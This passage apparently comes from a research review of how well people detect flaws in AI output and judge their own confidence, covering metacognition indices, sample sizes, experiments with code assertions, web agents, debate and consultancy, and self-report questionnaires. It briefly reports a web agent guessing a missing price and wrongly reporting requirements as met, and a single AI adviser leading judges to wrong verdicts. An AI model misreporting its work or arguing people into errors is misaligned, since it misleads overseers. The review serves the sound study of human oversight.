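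Suppose reviewers' true M-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a test of 200 judgements adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so ranking the reviewers would be nearly pointless. Now suppose 40 reviewers each judge 200 outputs with the AI's account of its work on screen and 200 without it, and the account lowers everyone's M-ratio by 0.15. Subtracting each person's two scores removes the lasting differences between people and leaves noise with a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. The average of the 40 differences has a standard error of 0.28 / √40 = 0.045, so the effect is more than three times its standard error and easy to detect. If the account affected some people more than others, the study would need more people.

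Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, drew attention to this pattern in well-known psychological tasks. One is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. Nearly everyone finds this harder when the word names a different colour, so even a small study can detect the effect. But the size of the effect varies so little between people that it is a poor way to tell them apart.

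Redesigning a task can make its measurements more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments in which redesigned decision-conflict tasks distinguished reliably between people in fewer than 100 trials. The redesign made people process the conflicting information more fully. The tasks did not measure confidence, so whether a similar redesign would make the M-ratio more reliable is unknown.

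### Few outputs and many reviewers

Researchers who can't collect many judgements from each person often recruit more people and show them all the same few outputs. This reduces the error that comes from the choice of people but does nothing about the error that comes from the choice of outputs. For an average hit rate,

(standard error)² ≈ (spread between reviewers)² / number of reviewers + (spread between flaws)² / number of flaws.

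A third term, for the remaining random variation, becomes negligible when there are many verdicts. Suppose some planted errors are much easier to catch than others, and their catch rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 10 errors, the second term alone gives a standard error of about eight points, even if 10,000 people take part. With 100 errors, that standard error falls to 2.5 points.

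Indices of confidence can be even more sensitive to a single output. Suppose people are right 75% of the time on a test of 20 outputs, and one flawed answer is so plausible that everyone accepts it with 95% confidence. That answer accounts for 5% of the verdicts but a fifth of the mistakes. If the reviewers' ratings otherwise resemble Reviewer A's, it lowers AUROC2 from 0.71 to about 0.61. A study of 1,000 reviewers would give 0.61 with a very small margin of error, but a repeat with 20 different outputs might give 0.71.

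Using the same outputs in every condition helps, because an output that is hard in both conditions affects them equally. But the difference between conditions may vary from one output to the next. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment on AI recommendations covered only 19 tasks, and more judgements of those tasks would not have shown whether the results hold for others. A mixed regression model can include differences between outputs, but it can't estimate them well from a few outputs. Experiments on perception largely avoid the problem because a computer can generate a new display for each judgement. The number of judgements recommended for those experiments is therefore the number of different outputs needed in a test of oversight.

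### How many judgements to collect

Rahnev recommends at least 100 judgements per person for comparisons within people, and ideally 400 or more for research on differences between people. Guggenmos settled on 400 as a minimum for the M-ratio. Collecting that many judgements is impractical when each output is a long piece of code, so researchers using such material can realistically compare conditions or groups but can't say much about an individual.

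The precision of AUROC2 also depends on the number of mistakes. In 400 verdicts, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time makes 80 mistakes, while one who is right 95% of the time makes only 20, which is too few for a precise estimate. Scoring acceptances and rejections separately splits these mistakes into even smaller groups.

Rahnev concludes that no alternative clearly beats the M-ratio, despite its faults. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge the doubts about its independence from accuracy, but still prefer the meta-d′ approach to AUROC2 when accuracy varies. Rahnev recommends reporting more than one measure, and his data support this. Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty are both supposed to measure metacognitive ability, but their correlation was only 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in three datasets. A person who ranks high on one may rank low on the other, so a conclusion based on a single index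 may not hold with another.

The table applies these recommendations to studies of oversight. The minimum for mean confidence comes from its high reliability across days.

| Purpose | Index | Minimum judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a person tends to give high or low ratings | Mean confidence | 50 per person |
| Compare conditions in the same people when accuracy is equal | AUROC2 | 100 per person in each condition |
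| Compare conditions in the same people when accuracy differs | M-ratio, checked with meta-noise | 100 per person in each condition, with d′ above 1 |
| Compare groups, such as trained and untrained reviewers | M-ratio, with accuracy in the analysis | 100 per person, and often several hundred people |
| Decide whose ratings to use when choosing verdicts to recheck | AUROC2, with everyone judging the same outputs | 400 per person |
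| Rank people by self-knowledge or relate it to another trait | M-ratio, checked with a second index | 400 per person, preferably over several days |

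## What experiments on checking AI output have found

People need minutes to check a piece of code, a web search or an argument produced by an AI, so experimenters have seldom collected more than ten verdicts per person, far too few to estimate an individual's M-ratio. The experiments can still show how often a group misses flaws and whether the group is more confident in its correct verdicts than in its incorrect ones. Few experiments report this difference in confidence, but some publish averages from which readers can calculate it.

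### Missed flaws and false alarms

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether ten AI-written assertions each described a function correctly. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a function's result has the required properties. Half of the assertions were wrong, and the errors were real mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The wrong assertion for it would raise an error on a correct result if the first list contained a shared element twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the right one accepted it.

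Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who check a web agent, an AI system that operates a browser to answer a question or complete a task. In a preliminary study, the agent was meant to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. For six people, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it, and only three of them noticed. In the final experiment, 12 employees of a technology firm each judged eight finished answers, four of which were wrong. They answered yes or no to "Is this result correct?" and then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

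Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19. In each of 448 "consultancy" sessions, one AI argued that a claim was true or that it was false, taking the wrong side about half the time. The judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds of conversation. These sessions are a kind of oversight task, because a judge whose final verdict contradicted the AI had in effect rejected its output.

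| | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Web agent's answers | 54% | 4% | 1.84 | 0.81 |
| One AI's case about a COVID-19 claim | 37% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The criterion, c, is positive in all three rows, so people were reluctant to reject. One possible reason is that about half of the outputs in these experiments were flawed, and people used to more reliable AI may have used a criterion suited to rarer flaws. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that programmers may also be biased towards accepting an AI's suggestions, or that it may take more effort to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. Their timings fit the second explanation, since programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it.

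The reluctance didn't extend to every item. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% of programmers caught the wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the right one. The differences in d′ between the rows are also uncertain. The values pool different kinds of people and items, the figure for the web agent depends on only two false alarms, and the judges of COVID-19 claims already had opinions before seeing the AI's arguments.

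### How sure people were when they missed a flaw

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was right in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect, a planted error that passed the checks, in the other two. Participants handed in a correct solution in 28 of the 71 silent-defect cases with usable results. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

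| Average rating on silent-defect tasks | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first three tasks | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, last three tasks | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Thoroughness, all tasks | 4.14 | 3.49 |

Confidence was only about 0.2 points higher when the participant had fixed the defect, while self-rated thoroughness was 0.65 points higher. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and not the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they had succeeded. A habit of giving high ratings can't explain this difference, because it compares each person with themselves. But people gave the rating afterwards, and someone who has just found and fixed a bug has good reason to believe that they checked thoroughly, so the higher rating may result from the discovery and be of little use for predicting it.

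In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory automatic check, which gave them some grounds for confidence. But in 23 cases they only reran the example provided or asked the agent to look for mistakes in general. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A test with a cancelled charge would pass despite the error, while a test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't see what it meant. Reviewers who base their confidence only on having run a test will feel equally sure whether or not that test could reveal the error.

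Participants gave a confidence of 4 or 5 to 34 of the 43 faulty solutions. These ratings are stronger evidence of poor discrimination than of poor calibration. They don't prove severe overconfidence, because they cover only the tasks people got wrong. Suppose that everyone submitted sound work on all the other tasks, where the code was either right from the start or visibly broken. Then 171 of the 214 solutions, or 80%, were right. A participant who always answered 4 out of 5, and meant 80% by it, would have been perfectly calibrated, like Reviewer C.

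Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, while their mean confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that calibration had improved. But if a rating of about 4 meant the same probability throughout, and that probability was above 51%, overconfidence on those tasks must have shrunk, because people were right more often with about the same confidence.

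Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Since nobody encountered more than two silent defects, the experiment can't show which individuals knew when they had missed one.

In the experiment on assertions, average confidence was nearly the same for hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances, ranging from 3.98 to 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5. Confidence had no significant link to being right in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between assertions. The programmers were right about 61% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 19 percentage points if a rating of 4 means 80%, or by about 29 points if the scale runs from a pure guess (50%) to certainty, which makes a 4 mean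 90%.

The poor discrimination is partly because the task was hard. An unbiased ideal observer with a d′ of 0.62 would have an AUROC2 of only about 0.60. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, that would correspond to a gap of roughly 0.35 points in average confidence between right and wrong verdicts. The widest difference among the four averages was 0.16, so the programmers probably did worse than the ideal observer would.

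### Displays and explanations that raise confidence

The final experiment on the web agent compared two ways of showing its work. The existing display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of assumptions the agent had made, and links from each of these to the relevant evidence. Every participant judged four answers with each display. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, and mean confidence was 4.17 and 4.60. The published percentages and averages imply these results:

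| | Old display: verdicts | Old display: confidence | New display: verdicts | New display: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Flawed answer accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Sound answer accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Sound answer rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | none |

People caught 13 of 24 flawed answers with either display, so the small rise in accuracy with the new display came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Confidence changed more. With the old display, people were much surer of the sound answers they accepted than of the flawed ones they accepted, so a second checker who started with the least confident acceptances would have tended to reach the missed flaws early. With the new display, this difference disappeared. Over all verdicts, the gap between people's confidence when they were right and when they were wrong fell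 from 1.18 points to −0.28, so they were slightly surer when wrong with the new display.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks raised confidence. They prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. But people who caught a flaw were faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 without it.

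This evidence is suggestive but weak. If the verdicts were independent, the change in how well confidence distinguished accepted answers that were sound from those that were flawed would be about twice its standard error. But the verdicts came from 12 people judging the same eight answers, so the uncertainty is larger. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report a large rise in confidence for missed flaws (0.85 standard deviations), with an interval from almost zero to 1.88.

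An explanation in words had a similar effect on the programmers. Kaufman and colleagues showed some assertions with a comment in plain English. Programmers were significantly more confident when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions than when there was no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Their accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, but this difference was not significant. They were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with comments that matched the assertion exactly, though even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment.

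*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read explanations from an AI. Longer explanations increased their confidence in the AI's answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This confidence measures how much people trusted the AI rather than how sure they were of their own verdicts.

Explanations can also help. According to the same review, von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations improved people's metacognition and their choice of tasks to delegate to an AI, provided the explanations showed how the AI's reasoning differed from their own. The benefit may not extend to reviewers, who judge finished work rather than decide who will do a task. Still, the finding suggests that showing reviewers where the AI reasoned differently from them is a better goal for a display than reassurance, because a difference gives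 them a reason to doubt a particular verdict.

### One AI adviser or two

Rahman and colleagues compared consultancy with debate between two copies of the same AI. Judges gave a verdict and their confidence, from 0 to 100, before and after each session. The Brier score improved after debate and worsened after consultancy, which they describe as a change in calibration. The score also depends on accuracy and discrimination, so it helps to subtract the uncertainty term, a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, which leaves the calibration term minus the resolution.

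| | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |
| Remainder | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

Debate lowered judges' Brier score by 0.041, of which 0.023 came from better verdicts and 0.018 from better use of confidence. We can't tell from the published figures whether the 0.018 came from calibration or discrimination. The part of the score due to their use of confidence was still positive after the debate, so judges would have scored better if they had reported 70% confidence every time.

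Consultancy raised the judges' Brier score by 0.069. The slight fall in accuracy explains only 0.003 of that, so nearly all of the increase came from changes in their confidence. Poorer calibration probably caused most of it, because the judges had little resolution to lose. Reviewer A, who discriminates well, has a resolution of 0.021, and losing that much would explain less than a third of the change. The judges' final score of 0.335 is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

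A single AI adviser (consultancy) often led judges away from the right verdict. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right verdict and the AI argued against it. The judge was still right at the end in only 49% of these sessions. The AI's arguments were more effective when they were true. In the 83 sessions where the judge began with the wrong verdict and the AI argued for the right one, 75% ended with the right verdict. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancy and by 10 in debate.

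The design weakens the comparison between the two formats. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. Their initial Brier score was no better than the one from the consultancies, so they didn't start with better judgement of the claims. But careful people may gain more from any conversation. Judges averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each, enough to compare the formats but too few to score individual judges.

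### When the AI is usually right

The experiments in *Confirmation bias* used an AI whose answers were right three times in four. An adviser that is wrong half the time is useful in an experiment, but people would be unlikely to keep using it. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban after talking to the AI. Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

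| | Read both arguments | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Those who read both arguments had the worse Brier score, although they were at least as accurate overall and more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. The study's explanation is that people who hadn't read the arguments deferred to the AI with more confidence, and the AI was usually right. Ranking the two groups by Brier score would favour the one that was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both possible answers, which doubles the score, so these figures may not be comparable with those for debate.)

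In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions of the same kinds. They gave a probability for each answer three times: before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. One group also received an AI-written list of points to look up. That group was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted all of the AI's answers without checking, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

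The list of points may have done some harm. The two groups moved equally far towards the AI's wrong answers, but the group with the list moved less towards its right answers. Experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

People's scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of six percentage points in the group with the list and four in the other. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points if each person independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right. Scores can be this close together when people mostly give the same answers to the same questions, as they do when they all defer to the same AI. Ten other people worked without any AI. They also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points, and the best two, with 90% and 88%, outscored all 106 people in the main experiment.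 Ten people are too few to measure that spread well, but a researcher who wants to find the best reviewers should still worry that showing everyone the same, usually right answer will remove most of the differences between them.

Each participant gave 48 verdicts and made about 13 mistakes, which is enough for a rough AUROC2 for each person and a much more precise average for each group. The published analysis instead used the log odds that people gave to the right answer. The final averages were equivalent to probabilities of about 76% with the list and 79% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This measure rises both when people are right more often and when they become more confident in answers that are already right, so it can't separate the two effects.

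### Judging one's own work with AI

Other experiments measure how well people judge what they produced with an AI's help. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people overestimated their scores on law-school admission problems by about four points. People working with an AI can lose points by accepting a wrong answer from it, overruling a right one, or misunderstanding the problem before asking. The overestimate shows that people didn't notice enough of these mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they were bad at checking the AI.

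People who overestimate themselves can also accept too little from an AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore advice they should have taken. In an oversight task, such people might raise more false alarms rather than miss more flaws.

Whether people become overconfident or underconfident may depend on the kind of help they get. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people diagnostic decisions to make with different amounts of support for memory and judgement. According to the abstract released under the title *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked unaided. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, and those who handed over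 both memory and judgement became underconfident. A change in either confidence or accuracy can cause such a mismatch. For example, if an AI makes people's decisions much better but they still report the confidence they would have had alone, they will be underconfident.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of AI assistants and learning, is unusual in reporting AUROC2 for individuals. It assigned 704 people across five conditions and measured their confidence in their answers to a final test. Average AUROC2 was 0.75 for people who had no AI and 0.70 for those who had an ordinary assistant. The five conditions didn't differ significantly. The 95% interval for the difference between these two averages runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, so the assistant may have reduced discrimination a good deal or not at all.

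The test had only six questions, too few for a stable AUROC2. The index needs at least one right and one wrong answer from each person, so the researchers had to leave out the 43% of participants who got every question right or every question wrong. Someone with five right answers and one mistake has only five pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, so changing a single rating can move their AUROC2 by 0.2 or more. People also underestimated their test scores, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with the ordinary assistant, though the differences between conditions were again not significant. These judgements were about people's own answers, but an oversight test with six outputs would have the same statistical problem, and scoring acceptances and rejections separately would make it worse.

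The table lists the experiments by the number of judgements per person. Dissanayake and colleagues' study falls between the two kinds because people rated solutions that the agent had written but that they might have changed themselves.

| Study | What people judged | Judgements per person | Confidence format | Indices reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | Two possible answers, with an AI's help | 4 | Probability, before and after | Accuracy, Brier score, log odds |
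| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code written with an agent | 6, of which 2 with silent defects | 1 to 5, after each task | Share of defects fixed, mean confidence |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Their own test answers | 6 | Rating of each answer, plus a predicted score | AUROC2, prediction error |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims argued by one AI or two | 6.6 consultancies, 8.8 debates | 0 to 100, before and after | Accuracy, Brier score, calibration curve |
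| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A web agent's answers | 8 | 1 to 7, after each verdict | Accuracy, mean confidence by outcome |
| Kaufman and colleagues | AI-written assertions | 10 | 0 to 5, for each verdict | Accuracy, mean confidence by outcome |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Their own score with AI help | 20 problems | Estimate of the score | Mean overestimation |
| *Confirmation bias*, second experiment | Two possible answers, one backed by an AI | 48 | Probability, three times per question | Accuracy, log odds |

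## Questionnaires and work records as substitutes for a test

Testing each reviewer on 400 outputs is expensive, so employers may want a cheaper way to score them. They can ask reviewers how they work with AI, or search records of past work for signs of good judgement. Neither method measures how sure a reviewer was of a particular verdict, so these scores can replace a test only if evidence links them to test results.

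### What the questionnaires contain

Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed the 13-item Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale over six studies with 1,341 participants. They adapted 90 statements from older questionnaires on critical thinking and cut them to 27, partly by having students and recent graduates sort them by topic. They then had 270 Americans rate these statements and used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. This left 13 statements in three groups, and the researchers confirmed the grouping in two further samples. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

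| Group | Statements | Example | Internal consistency (alpha) | Correlation after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 | "I try to check whether AI content is reliable" | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Motivation | 4 | "I try to understand why AI gives different answers" | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Reflection | 4 | "I often think about the ethical problems that AI content might cause" | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The total score is the mean of the three group averages. The verification group has five statements and the reflection group four, so a reflection statement about AI's effect on the environment counts slightly more than a verification statement about checking sources. An employer interested in error detection should therefore look at the verification score separately.

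Sidra and Mason's scale for collaborative AI metacognition, which sounds closer to self-knowledge, asks people to rate how often they do certain things when working with AI, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) used two of its items to adjust for initial differences between participants in a writing experiment. One item is about preparing suitable information for the AI, and the other is about reviewing one's own judgement before accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. A person who rates herself highly on the second believes she often reconsiders, but she may reconsider the wrong verdicts or change right ones to wrong ones.

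The Metacognitive Awareness Inventory, a long-established questionnaire for learners, also has an AI version. This version has 29 questions, rated from 1 to 5, on six subjects. Only two of these are about metacognition: knowledge of how AI affects one's learning, and regulation of one's work with AI. The other four are attitudes to AI, use of AI, knowledge of how AI works, and a sense of control. Someone who likes AI and uses it every day could therefore get a high overall score without much insight into their own thinking.

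*Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (Benazet i Montobbio, Rotter and Hernández-Leo, 2026) used this inventory to compare a session of hands-on exercises with a lecture on learning with AI. Among 126 engineering students, the score for knowledge of AI's effects on learning rose by 0.38 points after the exercises and 0.05 after the lecture. The students took no test of how well they judged their own learning, so the rise could mean either that they understood themselves better or that two hours of instruction had improved their opinion of their understanding. Benazet i Montobbio and colleagues acknowledge that the inventory has yet to be validated.

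### A questionnaire tested against a task

Lau and colleagues gave 191 people a fact-checking task in which a chatbot presented 12 statements, half of them true. Participants marked each statement as correct, incorrect or "unsure". The chatbot supplied a working link to relevant evidence for half the statements, while for the rest the link was missing, broken or irrelevant.

Each additional point on the questionnaire was associated with 6.9 percentage points more right answers. The questionnaire explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.25. If both scores follow bell curves, someone in the top half on the questionnaire has about a 58% chance of being in the top half on the task, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. That is far too weak for choosing individual reviewers. The underlying relationship is probably stronger, because a 12-statement test is noisy.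 If the task's reliability were 0.5, for example, correcting for that alone would raise the correlation to about 0.35.

A more serious problem for measuring self-knowledge is that Lau and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so people who admit what they don't know tend to score lower than people who guess. Suppose two people each know the truth about six of the 12 statements. If one marks the other six "unsure" and the other guesses, the first scores 50% and the second scores 75% on average.

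For statements with a useful link, each extra point on the questionnaire went with 3.5 percentage points more right answers and 3.5 points fewer "unsure" ones, so the share of mistaken answers hardly changed. Neither trend was statistically significant. High scorers seem to have committed to an answer more often, and successfully, without making fewer mistakes. The relationship with right answers was much stronger for statements without a useful link, at 10.3 points. Lau and colleagues think that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, which would be an advantage in a reviewer. But they didn't measure participants' knowledge of the subjects, so some high scorers may already have known more of the answers.

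Participants also reported how many of the statements they had checked. This number correlated at only about 0.15 with their questionnaire scores, although both were self-reports from the same session. A general statement such as "I often check" is evidently a poor predictor of what a person will do in the next 15 minutes.

In an earlier study in the series, Lau and colleagues expected high scorers to do better on a four-question test of whether people resist an obvious but wrong answer. High scorers did slightly worse, though not significantly. The explanation offered afterwards is that this test depends on numeracy and on having seen the questions before, which is plausible, since 83% of participants got at least two of the four right. But Lau and colleagues had chosen the test as a criterion, so the result should still count as some evidence against the measure's validity.

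### Why consistent answers don't show self-knowledge

Developers of questionnaires usually report *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of internal consistency. For k statements whose answers have an average correlation of r with each other, and similar spreads,

alpha = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

An alpha of 0.89 for the five verification statements implies an average correlation of about 0.62 between them. People who agree that they often look at the sources of AI content also tend to agree that they often check whether it is correct, as expected, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing.

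The formula doesn't take into account whether the answers are true. Suppose a questionnaire contained five versions of "I can tell when I have made a mistake". People with a high opinion of themselves would agree with all five and modest people with none, so alpha would be high even if the self-confident people were no better at noticing their mistakes than the modest ones. Alpha also differs from test-retest reliability. For the total score, Lau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two, though alpha was around 0.9.

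Comparing one questionnaire with another has a similar limit. The scale's correlation with a general questionnaire on critical thinking was 0.70, as high as its correlation with itself a week later, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the statistical model behind the first removes some random error. Much of what the scale measures may therefore be how far people see themselves as critical thinkers. Its correlation with a measure of the wish to make a good impression was almost zero. This is some evidence that people weren't deliberately flattering themselves, but it doesn't show that they judged themselves accurately.

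The main difficulty with questionnaires is that people make honest mistakes about their own judgment. Reviewers A and B from the first section could both truthfully agree with "When I feel very sure, I am usually right", since A is right on 90% of such verdicts and B on 75%. But B is no more often right when he gives a rating of 95% than when he gives 55%, and he would have to compare his ratings with the answer key to discover this. People who miss a flaw at work often never hear about it, so they can't make that comparison.

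### Self-ratings and demonstrated ability

Researchers have compared self-ratings of *AI literacy* (understanding AI, using it and evaluating its output) with test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that had measured both in the same people. The correlations were 0.21 among 120 adults, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156.

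With a correlation of 0.055, someone in the top half for self-rated literacy would have about a 52% chance of being in the top half on the test. Poor tests probably don't fully explain such a weak correlation. In the study of 514 people, the objective test correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test but at only 0.04 with self-ratings.

Verí shows that the estimate is fragile. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest study carries 77% of the weight and reports a p-value of 0.11 for its correlation, but a correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people should give about 0.02. This discrepancy is unexplained. Without that study, the estimate rises to 0.107 and the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, which is too wide to be useful. In a separate study of 288 teachers, 12 correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts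 of a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The evidence is good enough to show that self-ratings and test scores are not interchangeable, but not to establish exactly how weakly they are related.

Verí's result is a reason for caution about using self-ratings in place of performance, but none of this evidence concerns calibration. A person may misjudge how her knowledge of AI compares with other people's yet know very well which of her verdicts on AI output are likely to be wrong, or the reverse. Researchers would need a separate study to learn whether any questionnaire predicts AUROC2 or the M-ratio.

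*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaires with behaviour more directly. In a French middle school, 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the six prompts left out important information. Pupils could replace the prompt. They had to judge whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and could ask it further questions. Before the task, they completed one questionnaire about AI and another about metacognition in general.

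After correction for the number of comparisons, neither questionnaire predicted how pupils handled the prompts and answers. Their correlations with pupils' final scores were 0.01 for the AI questionnaire and 0.04 for the metacognition one. Pupils who were better at accepting good prompts and rejecting poor ones scored higher, by 1.8 points out of 20 for each unit of d′. The design accounts for part of that advantage, because pupils made their decisions about prompts and answers on the same six problems, and a poor prompt tends to produce a poor answer.

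These null results are also limited, because nobody had validated the AI questionnaire for this age group and the other questionnaire didn't mention AI. With 116 pupils, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.22, so a modest relationship remains possible. Clerc and colleagues also cite earlier work that used the same kind of problems and found that pupils who reported better regulation of their own thinking handled the chatbot better.

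People can also change how they work without noticing. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, 297 people wrote two business briefs with an AI. For the first, some had panels that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts. Afterwards, this group reported breaking the task into smaller steps more than the others did, but not setting clearer goals. In the second brief, written without the panels, their prompts were better in both respects. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that a list of steps is easy to see, while having a clearer goal may just feel like knowing what one wants. But the ratings and the prompts came from different tasks, so the mismatch may also reflect a change between the two.

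### When self-report is the right method

Questionnaires can record things that only the respondent knows, or that the respondent knows best. The participants who had the extra panels wrote better briefs but found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding. An essay score couldn't have shown this, and a designer needs to know it because people may abandon a tool they find tiring. Verí argues that a questionnaire is appropriate for measuring how capable people feel when they use AI, but that problems arise when an employer treats the answer as proof that they are capable.

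Questionnaires are also suitable for measuring trust. Verí describes a three-question scale whose scores changed when researchers made an AI system more or less trustworthy. The scores also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But neither high nor low trust is a skill. To find out whether trust is appropriate, a researcher has to check whether it rises and falls with the quality of the system.

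Every index in the previous sections depends on self-reported confidence. Those indices work because each rating applies to a specific verdict that the researcher can check. A questionnaire about confidence in general doesn't tie ratings to specific verdicts. It might still identify people who tend to give high ratings, since that tendency is stable, but whether their ratings are too high depends on how often they are right.

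### A profile built from work records

Work records show what people did, so they avoid honest mistakes in self-description. Sinha and Pandey tried to identify good reviewers from the records of an AI-assisted accounting system made by their employer, Docyt. The AI assigns each transaction to categories such as vendor and account, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects the result. Over six months, 483 reviewers made 541,621 such decisions for 1,184 businesses and confirmed the AI's work 71% of the time.

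The unit of analysis was a pair consisting of one reviewer and one client business. For each of the 3,579 pairs with at least 20 events, Sinha and Pandey calculated a profile of apparent expertise:

profile = 0.4 × time score + 0.3 × (1 − share of own decisions later revised) + 0.3 × consistency.

The time score is 1 when reviews take 30 to 300 seconds on average, and lower when they are much faster or slower. Consistency is the average length of an unbroken run of confirmations or corrections, divided by five and capped at 1.

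Sinha and Pandey then checked the profile against whether the corrections survived, meaning that no other reviewer later overturned them. Among pairs with few self-revisions, they called those with a survival rate of at least 85% experts and the rest overconfident.

| Group | Pairs | Average profile (out of 100) | Corrections that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

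The profile ranked the groups the wrong way round. Sinha and Pandey conclude that decisive behaviour can't distinguish a well-calibrated expert from an overconfident novice, and that calibration is what makes a reviewer valuable.

### Whether the records show calibration

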